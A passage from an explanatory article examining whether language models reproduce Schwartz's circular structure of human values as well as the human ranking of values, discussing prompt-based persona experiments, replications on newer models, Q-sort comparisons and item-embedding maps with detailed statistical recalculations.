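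The circle also provides information that a ranking lacks. *Value incoherence precedes value change* calls the associations between values a fundamental feature of the theory, because they make values more than a list of unrelated motivations. Schwartz argued in 1994 that the structure lets researchers relate a person's priorities to other variables "as an integrated whole". If people who rate universalism highly tend to support a policy, for instance, the circle gives researchers a reason that the ranking alone does not to expect the link to weaken for values further around the circle and reverse on the far side.

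The objection is much stronger when there are no priorities. Pellert and colleagues obtained their map from the meaning of the questionnaire items, without asking a model to rate them, and *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports a similar pattern among directions inside a model that correspond to the ten values. Neither map ranks the values by importance. By Schwartz's definition, such a circle is evidence that a model represents the relations between values as people do, but not that it has a value system.

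## An experiment that measured both in six models

Rozen and colleagues tested the ranking and the circle on the same answers, so their study is the most direct check on whether one occurs without the other in practice. The six models they tested, all released in 2023 or 2024, are old by now: the March 2023 version of GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 2 (9B and 27B). Researchers have since repeated only part of the experiment on newer models.

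### Five ways to produce respondents

Each model rated all 57 items of the PVQ-RR in a single session and did so 300 times with each of five prompts. The prompts share the same instructions, which ask how much each person described "is like you", and differ in what they add:

| Prompt | Addition to the instructions |
|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing |
| Value anchor | "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase for one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" |
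| Demographic | An age, a gender, a field of work and a hobby, drawn at random |
| Generated persona | A two- or three-sentence character sketch that the model wrote beforehand |
| Names | A title and a surname, such as Ms. Rios, from 300 combinations covering five ethnic groups |

Rozen and colleagues ran every model and prompt at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0.0 the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, and at 0.7 its answers vary more from run to run. With 300 runs for each combination of six models, five prompts and two temperatures, there were 18,000 questionnaires, though Gemma 2 27B gave no usable answers to the demographic prompt at temperature 0.0.

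The anchor phrases come from a different values questionnaire, the Best-Worst Refined Values scale. The prompts therefore refer to the same 19 values as the PVQ-RR without repeating its items.

### The rankings

Rozen and colleagues ranked the values by each model's centred averages and compared this ranking with that of the 49 human groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. Many combinations of model and prompt gave a Spearman coefficient above 0.8. With value anchoring, the coefficients ranged from 0.75 to 0.85.

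Rozen and colleagues compared their human benchmark with representative samples from the European Social Survey, and the two rankings correlated at 0.79. The rankings from most of the models are therefore about as close to the benchmark as the ranking from another set of people, although the survey comparison probably used the ten broader values and so isn't exactly equivalent.

The clear exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, whose ranking correlated very little with the human one. It ranked conformity–rules first and benevolence–caring 18th, whereas people ranked them 16th and first.

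Part of the agreement between the models and people comes from the three lowest-ranked values. At temperature 0.0, all six anchored models put tradition 17th and the two power values in the last two places, and people also rank these three lowest. Without them, the coefficients recalculated from the published tables fall from 0.75–0.83 to 0.57–0.71. The models still share much of the human order, but less than the coefficients for the full list suggest.

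The six anchored models also differ from people in similar ways. All six rank universalism–tolerance, universalism–nature, humility and conformity–rules higher than people do, and rank face lower. For example, people put universalism–nature 12th, while the models put it between 4th and 10th. Three companies built these models, so chance is unlikely to explain the similarity. The result for humility deserves less weight because the questionnaire measures it poorly even in people.

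### The maps

To measure the circular structure, Rozen and colleagues mapped the correlations across the 300 runs and compared each map with the human one. The table gives the Procrustes mismatch, which is lower for a more human-like map.

| Model | Temperature | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic | Persona | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
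| GPT-4 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.0 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
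| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0 | – | 0.16 | – | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| **Average** | | **0.70** | **0.15** | **0.40** | **0.36** | **0.39** |

(The last row is a calculation from the others.)

The scores appear to come from maps scaled to a standard size. On that scale, random labels on an idealised ring average 0.92, and about one random labelling in 20 scores below 0.80. GPT-4 also scored 0.92 with the basic prompt at temperature 0.0, and several other basic-prompt scores were 0.80 or higher. Without a persona, then, these models mostly showed little or no trace of the human circle.

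The best anchored maps are as human-like as a typical human group's. For maps of standard size, the mismatch is roughly 1 − φ², where φ is the average congruence over the two axes. The average congruence of the 49 human groups corresponds to a mismatch of about 0.10. With anchoring, Gemini, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B reach 0.10 or 0.11. GPT-4's mismatch is 0.22 or 0.23, which is worse than the 0.19 or so that a human group with congruences of 0.95 on one axis and 0.85 on the other would have.

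Rozen and colleagues also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the anchored models' value structures and the human one. These seem to restate the mismatch result rather than add separate evidence, since √(1 − mismatch) gives 0.88 for a mismatch of 0.23 and 0.95 for 0.10.

Anchoring does not always perform best. The demographic prompt does better for Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0.7 (0.15 against 0.17 for anchoring), and the generated personas match anchoring for GPT-4 at the same temperature.

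Unlike the missing demographic score, the basic score for Gemma 2 27B is missing because some values never varied across its 300 runs, which left their correlations undefined. This suggests that Rozen and colleagues correlated raw scores, because centring would normally have made a constant value appear to vary. They describe centring only for the rankings.

To check the procedure, they also gave the two Llama models the items one at a time. The rankings did not change significantly, and anchoring still produced the best maps, with mismatches of 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger one. Some of the other maps changed a lot. The larger model's mismatch fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with generated personas at temperature 0.7, but rose from 0.44 to 0.69 with names.

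### Nearly the same ranking, a different circle

The published tables list every value's average score under the names and anchor prompts, so anyone can recalculate the rank correlations and set them beside the mismatches. These are the results at temperature 0.0:

| Model | Names: ρ with human ranking | Names: mismatch | Anchor: ρ with human ranking | Anchor: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
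| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

Anchoring gives the better map in all six models, but the names prompt gives the better ranking in four of them. Anyone who chose a prompt by its ranking would usually have chosen the one with the less human-like circle. (GPT-4's 0.91 partly reflects ties. Its six highest-ranked values all have the same average to two decimals, a sign that it gave their items the same rating in almost every run.)

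Gemini is the clearest case. The table shows its full rankings:

| Value | People | Names, 0.0 | Anchor, 0.0 | Names, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 1 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 2 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Self-direction–action | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Self-direction–thought | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Universalism–concern | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Universalism–tolerance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
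| Security–societal | 7 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Security–personal | 8 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Hedonism | 9 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Achievement | 10 | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| Face | 11 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Universalism–nature | 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Stimulation | 13 | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 14 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| Humility | 15 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Conformity–rules | 16 | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Tradition | 17 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
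| Power–resources | 18 | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Power–dominance | 19 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| *Sum of squared rank differences* | | *188* | *244* | *584* |
| *ρ with people (calculated)* | | *0.84* | *0.79* | *0.49* |
| *Mismatch of the map* | | *0.71* | *0.11* | *0.57* |

At temperature 0.0, the names and anchor rankings are almost the same, correlating with each other at 0.95, more closely than either does with the human ranking. But the anchored map is about as human-like as a typical human group's, while the names map scores lower than a map showing only one of Schwartz's two oppositions would (about 0.50). One real model with one questionnaire therefore shows what the four invented respondents illustrated, that similar value rankings can come with different map structures.

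Raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered Gemini's rank correlation under the names prompt from 0.84 to 0.49, but its mismatch improved slightly, from 0.71 to 0.57. In the ranking, benevolence–caring fell from 3rd place to 13th and humility rose from 9th to 2nd. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the value hierarchy stayed consistent across prompts, but this ranking is a substantial exception. With anchoring, Gemini's ranking was identical at both temperatures.

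### Why anchoring produces a circle

An anchor changes how a model rates other values besides the one it names. A model answering as a person who obeys all rules and laws tends to rate nearby values, such as tradition, high and values across the circle, such as stimulation, low.

To measure this, Rozen and colleagues arranged the scores by circular distance from the anchor and averaged them over all 19 anchors. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe this as shifting each curve so that the anchored value comes first. Each value then appears once at every distance, so differences in the values' general importance cancel out and only the effect of distance remains.

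The averaged scores were highest for the anchored value, nearly as high for its neighbours and lowest for values on the opposite side of the circle. In five of the six models, the scores roughly followed a sine wave. This matches the cosine model in the previous section. The anchor sets the direction in which a respondent leans, so neighbouring values correlate positively and opposite values negatively.

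Gemma 2 9B did not follow the sine wave, although its anchored maps are among the most human-like in the study. A circular map doesn't require a neat sine wave, because in Browne's model correlations can fall with distance in other ways and still fit a circle. The averaged curve can also hide irregularities, because a misplaced value contributes only one of the 19 scores at each distance.

### Did the anchors build the circle in?

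Rozen and colleagues chose anchors from all the way around Schwartz's circle, which guaranteed a sample with respondents who lean in every direction. The circle in the answers may therefore simply reflect the circle in the prompts.

Rozen and colleagues reply that even the anchor prompt gives instructions on only one value, so the model has to infer how such a person would rate the other 18.

A short calculation supports them. Suppose a model raised the anchored value by the same amount each time and left the other 18 unchanged. If all 19 anchors were equally common, each value would be high in one run out of 19. Its variance would be proportional to (1/19)(18/19), and its covariance with any other value to −(1/19)². Every pair would then correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06, whether the two values were neighbours or opposites, and the map would show no circle. The model therefore has to supply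 the relations between the values, since the prompts only make the respondents differ.

This answers the charge that the result is trivial, but the source of the spread still matters. Human participants aren't recruited by their favourite value, so the range of leanings in a human sample comes from the people who took part. An anchored sample can therefore show that a model's answers reflect which values go together, but not that the model would produce a population with human-like variety without the anchors.

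The prompts that name no value are a better test of that, and their results are mixed. Of the 35 maps from demographic details, generated personas and names, nine have a mismatch of 0.23 or less, which makes them at least as good as the worst anchored map. Seven of the nine come from the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 9B at temperature 0.7 scored 0.12 with only titles and surnames, so at least one model can produce a human-like circle without anchors. But the same model scored 0.23 with the same names at temperature 0.0, and Gemini scored 0.71, so the circle is much less dependable without anchors.

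The anchored result also leaves open how the model arrives at the relations. Rozen and colleagues suggest that it has a "deeper, implicit understanding of human value structures", which it may have learned from its original training text or from later fine-tuning. A more modest explanation is that the model knows what the items mean and rates them by their similarity to the anchor phrase. Pellert and colleagues used only the items' meanings for their map. Scores would fall with distance under either explanation.

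*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives a reason for caution about personas in general. It compared the effect of demographic personas on questionnaire scores with real differences between groups of people. The personas usually shifted the scores in the right direction, but by about three times as much as in people. If anchors have a similar effect, they would make the circle look cleaner. In the cosine model with a noise variance of 1, for example, opposite values correlate at −0.33 when the leanings have a strength of 1 and at −0.82 when they have a strength of 3. The stronger pattern would be much easier to recover from a limited sample.

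The other study, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), used everyday scenarios to test whether ten frontier models could keep to an assigned value. The models were worse at acting as a person who holds a given value than at recognising which value a choice expressed. Anchoring may therefore work better on a questionnaire, whose items are close in meaning to the anchor phrases, than in situations where the model has to decide what the value implies.

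### Newer models

The closest thing to a replication is *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), by Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, one of whom worked on the original study. They gave seven models the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures the ten original values. Three of the models, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, date from 2025. The prompts are longer than the original anchors. One begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then describes social status, prestige and control over people and resources. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0.7.

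The maps of all seven models were circular. Yehudai and colleagues define their similarity score as one minus the Procrustes mismatch, which they print as a percentage. When the ten values had equal shares of the sample, the scores were:

| Model | Similarity to the human structure | Implied mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 84.4 | 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.6 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.8 | 0.19 |
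| Llama 3 8B | 79.5 | 0.21 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 78.2 | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.6 | 0.26 |

(The last column is only approximate, because the paper elsewhere describes the scores as correlations.)

The effect of anchoring therefore still appears when the questionnaire, wording and models change, but newer models do not score higher. The two GPT-OSS models scored lowest, below the much older Flan-T5-XXL.

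Yehudai and colleagues also changed the make-up of the sample, which bears on the objection about spread. Witte and colleagues had found that up to 53 percent of people have no single dominant value. In one version, the simulated population followed the human shares of dominant values, and the model without any value prompt represented the other 53 percent. The average similarity rose from 79.4 with equal shares to 82.8, so the circle evidently does not depend on a perfectly even set of anchors. However, answers from a model without a persona tend to vary little, so the anchored runs probably still account for most of the correlations, even when they make up less than half of the sample.

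The wording of the prompt mattered more in another of their tests, in which the models answered yes-or-no questions about politics, ethics and personality. When the prompts described the values in full, openness and conservation produced opposite patterns of answers, as did self-transcendence and self-enhancement. These oppositions appeared less consistently when the prompts only named the values. A model may need a description of a value to infer what else a person who holds it would care about.

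*Teaching Values to Machines* does not compare rankings, so it replicates only half of the original experiment. The survey of 106 models by Zhang and colleagues includes more recent systems, such as Claude Opus 4.6, but it compares average profiles and their spread and does not test for the circle. Its results suggest that such a test could be difficult without personas, since 11 of the 21 models it lists individually gave answers that varied less than those of any national group of people. No published study appears to have measured both the ranking and the circle in models released in 2026.

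### The missing combination

No model in the six-model experiment combined a human-like circle with a clearly non-human ranking, but the other three combinations from the previous section all occurred. Among the names and anchor results with a mismatch of 0.23 or less, the lowest recalculated rank correlation is 0.75.

The design did little to push the models toward that combination. No prompt described a society with unusual priorities, and the anchors favoured each value in turn, so their effects on the averages largely cancelled out. The averages therefore mainly reflect the general importance each model gives to each value, and in these models the order of importance resembles the human one.

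Using more anchors for power and fewer for benevolence would raise the average for power relative to benevolence, but probably not enough to reverse their order. In Gemini's anchored answers at temperature 0.0, the averages for benevolence–caring and power–dominance are 3.66 points apart. In the cosine model, a shared lean can change the gap between two opposite values by at most 2a, so a would have to exceed 1.83 to reverse the order even if every respondent leaned straight towards power. Respondents who all lean the same way also vary too little to show a circle. A more promising test would be to tell the model that everyone it plays belongs to a society that prizes status above kindness, and then vary the anchors within that society.

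## Whose answers are correlated: repeated runs, personas and single profiles

Anchoring made each of the six models' respondents differ by giving each respondent a different value to hold. When only names distinguished its respondents, Gemini ranked the values in almost the same order but produced a very different map. The presence or absence of a circle therefore reflects whatever made the respondents differ.

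Many model studies mix several sources of difference. If personas answer the questionnaire more than once, the covariance of two values across all the answers has two parts:

total covariance = average covariance between runs of the same persona + covariance of the personas' averages

Suppose the model rates everything slightly higher in some runs than in others, which gives self-direction and conformity a covariance of +0.10 within each persona. The personas' averages have a covariance of −0.30. With the same model behavior, a researcher who runs each persona once will find a covariance of −0.20, while one who averages ten runs per persona will find −0.29, because averaging divides the within-persona covariance by ten.

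### Repeated runs of one model

When every run has the same prompt, the runs differ only because the model chooses words partly at random. If the model also answers each item in a fresh session, its rating of one item cannot influence its rating of another. The expected correlation between any two values is then zero before centring, so the map shows only noise, however well the model understands the values.

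If the model answers all the items in one session, each answer can depend on earlier ones. A run that happens to start with a high rating for novelty might continue with high ratings for freedom and low ratings for obedience. A circular structure across such runs would mean the model stays consistent, within each run, with a leaning it picked up by chance. That is a kind of coherence, but a model with firm priorities would not pick up a new leaning in each run.

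The absence of a circle is therefore weak evidence against a human-like structure. If one person completed the questionnaire 300 times in a week, their answers would vary mostly because of mistakes and changes in mood, and nobody tests Schwartz's theory that way. The poor maps that Rozen and colleagues obtained from the basic prompt could come from a model with no value structure or from one whose priorities hardly change between runs.

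### Populations of personas

If the correlations between values across personas form a circle, then the model portrays people who differ in one value as differing in others the way real people do. This does not show that the model itself has priorities, since the same model answers as personas who love power and as personas who despise it.

The result also depends on which personas the researcher chose. Surnames carry little information about people's values, so a poor map from names may only reflect that lack of information. Demographic details can produce a lopsided map if, for example, the model associates older people with tradition and younger people with novelty but associates no other value differences with those details. The map will then show openness opposite conservation and little else. The researcher would have to add personas who differ in kindness and ambition before concluding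 that the model lacks the second opposition.

### When a simulated population varies too little

A set of personas can match every human average and still vary too little, or vary in the wrong directions. Two earlier findings seem to conflict on this point. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, about half of the models listed individually varied less than any national group of people. But *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reported that demographic personas shifted scores about three times as much as real group differences.

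Both can be true, because the variance of a population is the variance between its groups plus the variance within them. These invented standard deviations for one value show how:

| | Between groups | Within groups | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Personas | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The personas exaggerate the group differences threefold, yet as a population they vary less than half as much as people. The model in this example answers as a typical retired teacher and leaves out most of what makes retired teachers differ from one another. The two studies are compatible with this pattern but don't establish it, because they used different models and methods.

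The effect on the circle depends on which variation is missing. The correlations do not change if every score moves half as far from its average, but the circle weakens if the leanings shrink while the noise stays the same. In the cosine model, opposite values correlate at −a²/(a² + 2σ²), which is −0.67 when a is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, and −0.33 when a falls to 0.5. A six-point scale can weaken the circle further, because a small leaning may be too small to turn a 5 into a 4. The rating is then the same for every persona, and the correlation disappears.

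If the noise shrinks instead, the correlations become too strong. That could explain why the trait correlations in *From Five Dimensions to Many* followed the human pattern but were stronger. If the personas vary along only one of Schwartz's two oppositions, the circle collapses towards a line. Comparing averages would not reveal any of these problems, so researchers should publish the standard deviation of every value alongside its average.

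### Panels of different models

When each model counts as one respondent, the differences between respondents come from training data, company policy and fine-tuning. A circle would mean that models differ along the same lines as people do, so that a model which favours security more than the others also favours conformity more and stimulation less. Schwartz's theory does not predict this for products that companies tune towards similar goals. If all the models had nearly the same priorities, their answers would not form a circle, even if each model could portray human differences perfectly.

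Panels are also small. The correlation between two unrelated values typically differs from zero by about 0.30 with 12 models, 0.19 with 30 and 0.10 with 106. Versions of the same model resemble one another, so the effective number of models is lower than the count.

Adding runs does not solve this. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues correlated values across 40 questionnaires, ten from each of four models. If a model's runs barely differ, those correlations mainly reflect differences between the four models, which may be one reason several neighbouring values correlated negatively. Ye and colleagues treated 693 combinations of model and instruction as respondents, so their factors mix differences between models with differences between instructions.

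### The profile of a single respondent

One completed questionnaire has no correlations across respondents, but its scores can still follow the circle. If a respondent cares most about stimulation, the scores should fall gradually on both sides of that value and be lowest among the values opposite.

Witte and colleagues define an ideal ranking for each of the ten values. In the stimulation ranking, hedonism and self-direction share second and third place, then come achievement and universalism, then power and benevolence, and security, conformity and tradition share the last three places. A researcher correlates a person's ranking with all ten ideal rankings and keeps the highest coefficient. If that coefficient is below 0.50, the person counts as unclassified.

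The method comes from Gollan and Witte (2014). *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2017) applied it to 329 Australian children aged 5 to 12. The children watched short animations of 20 narrow values in sets of five, and from each set chose the value most like them and the one least like them. The researchers combined the results into ten broader values and compared each child's profile with ten smooth curves. Each curve falls from 1 at the favourite value through 0.81, 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81 to −1 at the opposite value.

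The highest correlation averaged 0.58 for the children and 0.61 for Gollan and Witte's adults. But random profiles average 0.49 because the method keeps the best of ten attempts, so the 0.50 threshold for passing is lenient. A simplified calculation using Pearson's coefficient and letting the curve peak anywhere gives a lower chance average of 0.43, but still puts 37 percent of random profiles above 0.50. Among the five-year-olds, 53 percent passed and the average was 0.52, so the evidence for a circle within individual children of that age is weak. At age 12, 80 percent passed.

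The test is stricter with the 19 values of the PVQ-RR. By the same calculation, random profiles average 0.30, and only about one in ten exceeds 0.50. The longer questionnaire is therefore better for testing a single profile, whether from a person or a model.

Gemini's answers under the names prompt at temperature 0.0 show that a smooth profile can occur without a circular map. The best-fitting wave correlates at 0.82 with Gemini's average ranking, compared with 0.67 for the human ranking. Gemini put universalism and benevolence near the top and power at the bottom, and the values between them mostly followed in order. Yet the correlations across its 300 runs gave a map with a mismatch of 0.71. Similarly, 300 copies of one person whose priorities followed the circle perfectly would each have a smooth profile, but they would not produce a circular map because there would be no differences between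 them to correlate.

The reverse is possible as well. These four respondents follow the cosine model with a = 1, but the group as a whole rates openness and conservation high and the other two values low:

| Respondent leans towards | Openness | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Conservation | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
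| Self-enhancement | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Across the respondents, opposite values correlate at −1 and neighbours at 0, so the correlations form a perfect circle. But each respondent gives their two highest ratings to two opposite values. For the respondent in the first row, the best-fitting wave accounts for only 18 percent of the variation in the scores.

### Does the circle exist within people?

This matters for Schwartz's theory because he explains the circle by how hard it is for an individual to pursue some goals in the same act. Most of the evidence, however, comes from correlations across people, which can form a circle even when each person rates opposite values highly, as the four respondents show.

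Collins and colleagues credit Gollan and Witte, and then Borg, Bardi and Schwartz, with the first tests of whether the circle exists within individual adults. Both teams concluded that it does. Such tests can use unfolding, which places people and values on the same map so that each person lies closest to the values they rate highest. Unfolding does not assume a circle, so the values could form another shape. In five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, the values formed a circle in largely the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well.

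That is stronger evidence than the average of 0.61 for ideal curves, which is only moderately above chance. But unfolding still estimates the positions of the values from many people's answers at once. It tests whether one shared map fits each person's priorities, and one person's answers would not provide enough data to draw that map.

Other researchers look for the conflict in what people do. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* used repeated reports from daily life to measure the values behind 13,873 acts by 374 people. The values formed a circle only for acts that people chose freely. This fits Schwartz's explanation, since people can express their priorities only when they have a choice.

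Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, argue that the usual test of Schwartz's theory fails to separate several distinct questions. They distinguish value traits, a person's general priorities on the PVQ-RR, from value states, the importance of values in everyday actions over a week. Traits and states can each have a structure between people and another within people, which makes four structures. In three overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults, all four were stable over time and partly matched Schwartz's circle. They consider the within-person structure of value states the most accurate test of the theory.

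Value structure within people can also be studied through change over time. The studies of children and adolescents described earlier found that changes in values follow the circle, and *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports the same from four longitudinal studies. These findings support a circular structure in how individuals' values change, but a person's priorities at any one moment need not form a smooth wave.

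People can also know how values relate even if their own priorities don't follow that pattern. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) had 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil judge how similar values are in meaning, for example by sorting them into piles. Their judgments produced layouts that broadly resembled Schwartz's circle, both between and within participants. A participant could produce such a layout without caring about any of the values.

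Overall, the evidence favours some form of circle within individual people, but the strength of the finding varies with the method. The closest equivalent of value states in a model could be measured by keeping the prompt or persona fixed, giving the model many situations in which it has a real choice, and scoring the values in each response. A circle in those scores would describe how the model trades values off from one situation to the next, which can't be learned from repeated questionnaires or from many personas.

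### How people and models sorted 140 moral statements

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Jingting Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) compares structures that come from different sources of variation. Thirty-five people and 12 models ordered the same 140 moral statements, such as "Rules should apply equally to everyone, regardless of their social status." The researchers had assigned each statement to one of the 19 Schwartz values.

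The people did a Q-sort, a task in which respondents place statements in columns of fixed size. The sort had nine columns, from −4 to +4, with room for 8 statements in each end column and 28 in the middle one. The models listed all 140 statements from most to least important, and a program divided each list into columns of the same sizes. Each model did this ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, which produced 240 model sorts.

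Zheng and colleagues then built two kinds of map. For the human map, they grouped people with similar sorts into three viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. Each statement's coordinates are its scores in the three viewpoints. For a model's map, they found the three main patterns of variation across its ten runs at one temperature. They rotated the human map to fit each model's map and correlated the coordinates to get a similarity score, φ. They also correlated the distances between statements on the two maps.

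The table shows some of the results. Stability is the average correlation between a model's runs at the same temperature.

| Model | Temperature | Stability | Map similarity (φ) | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.7 | 0.608 | 0.341 | 0.106 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0 | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.122 |
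| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 0.863 | 0.139 | −0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0 | 1.000 | None | None |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | 0 and 0.7 | 1.000 | None | None |

The highest map similarity in the study is GPT-5.1's 0.372, and the median is 0.174. Unrelated maps of this size would score roughly 0.1, because the comparison picks the best rotation. The highest scores are therefore above chance but far from a close match, and several others are no better than chance.

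In five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the runs were identical, so there was no variation from which to compute a map. Zheng and colleagues treat these scores as undefined rather than low, which is right because a model that reproduced one of the human viewpoints exactly in all ten runs would also have no map.

Zheng and colleagues measured priorities separately by correlating each model's average sort with the three human viewpoints and keeping the best match. These matches were weak, with a median correlation of 0.143 and a maximum of 0.332. Across the combinations that had a map, models with more human-like priorities tended to have less human-like maps (correlation −0.409). They take this as evidence that average profiles do not capture structure.

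### Why the −0.409 is weak evidence

This correlation is based on only 17 combinations with a usable map according to the text, or 19 according to the published results. For both counts, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 8 to 10 percent of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because the 19 combinations come from only ten models, nine of which appear twice.

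Inconsistency between runs may also explain it. Across the 19 combinations, stability and map similarity correlate at −0.71, so less consistent models tend to have maps that resemble the human one more. When runs are nearly identical, only a few statements move and the rest crowd together, so the map is unlikely to match the widely spread human one. Inconsistent runs also blur a model's average sort, which weakens its resemblance to any viewpoint. Inconsistency could therefore raise map similarity while lowering resemblance to viewpoints.

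A more basic problem is that the two kinds of map represent different things. On the human map, two statements are close together if each of the three viewpoints gives them similar priority. On a model's map, they are close together if they move up and down together from run to run, so the map records deviations from the model's own average. A model could therefore have the same priorities as most participants and still get a map similarity close to chance, if its runs differed only by small random slips. A fairer comparison would add each model's average sort to the 35 human sorts and check which viewpoint, if any, it belongs to.

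The human viewpoints are also an awkward standard for priorities, because they hardly agree with one another. Their published scores correlate at about 0.10, 0.35 and −0.02, partly because the analysis looks for distinct viewpoints. By that measure, a model with a best match of 0.33 resembles one human viewpoint about as well as the two most similar viewpoints resemble each other. The name Liberty & Accountability is also puzzling, because that viewpoint's lowest column contains statements against government control of information and in favour of holding people accountable for benefiting from unjust systems. If the analysis reversed that viewpoint's direction, the match with the models' priorities would be wrong, but map similarity would not change, since the rotation can flip an axis.

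The sorting task may have added noise. Nearly all the statements are principles that most people would endorse, but the fixed columns force 56 of the 140 below zero, and the lowest column is labelled "extremely unacceptable". For models, wording is another source of noise. GPT-5.1 had the most human-like map, but its order of priorities did not hold when Zheng and colleagues rephrased the prompt. Its average orders under the different wordings correlated at only 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at 0.7.

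Neither map tests Schwartz's circle, which the study assumes. Such a test would also be difficult with these statements because they leave out much of the circle. Universalism–concern has 42 statements and hedonism has one, while stimulation, power–resources and humility have none.

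## A circle without a ranking: item embeddings and internal value directions

A circle can appear even when nobody has answered a questionnaire. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding of "It is important to her to have a good time" depends on what the sentence means and contains no judgement about whether having a good time matters.

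### From the wording of the items to a map

Pellert and colleagues applied this to the 57 items of the PVQ-RR in five steps:

1. They computed an embedding for each item, averaging the female and male versions of the questionnaire.
2. They subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one.
3. They averaged the three items for each value, which left 19 lists of numbers.
4. They correlated every pair of values across the positions in the lists.
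5. They mapped the correlations with MDS and rotated the map to fit the human one.

In step 4, each position in the list takes the place of a respondent. The best of the five models, Linq-Embed-Mistral, represents each text as 4,096 numbers, so each correlation is calculated from 4,096 pairs of numbers.

With that model, the 171 correlations between values agreed well with those in the pooled data from the 49 human groups. The two sets correlated at 0.74, so the embeddings account for 55 percent of the variance in the human correlations. The maps agreed less well:

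| Embedding model | Congruence, first axis | Congruence, second axis | Average Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gemini embedding | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Jina v3 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| KaLM mini | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

The paper's title claims results "on par with human data". That is fair for Cronbach's alpha, which averages 0.70 in people, but generous for the map. Its congruences of 0.88 and 0.82 imply a mismatch of roughly 0.28, compared with about 0.10 for a typical human group and 0.23 for the worst anchored map in the six-model experiment. The other four embedding models did worse than this one.

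The weakest of them, mpnet-personality, is the only one trained specifically on psychological questionnaires. Its developers trained it on the size of the correlations between items and ignored the sign. It may therefore have learned that opposites are closely related, which is true in a sense but makes it a poor basis for a map that has to separate opposites from neighbours.

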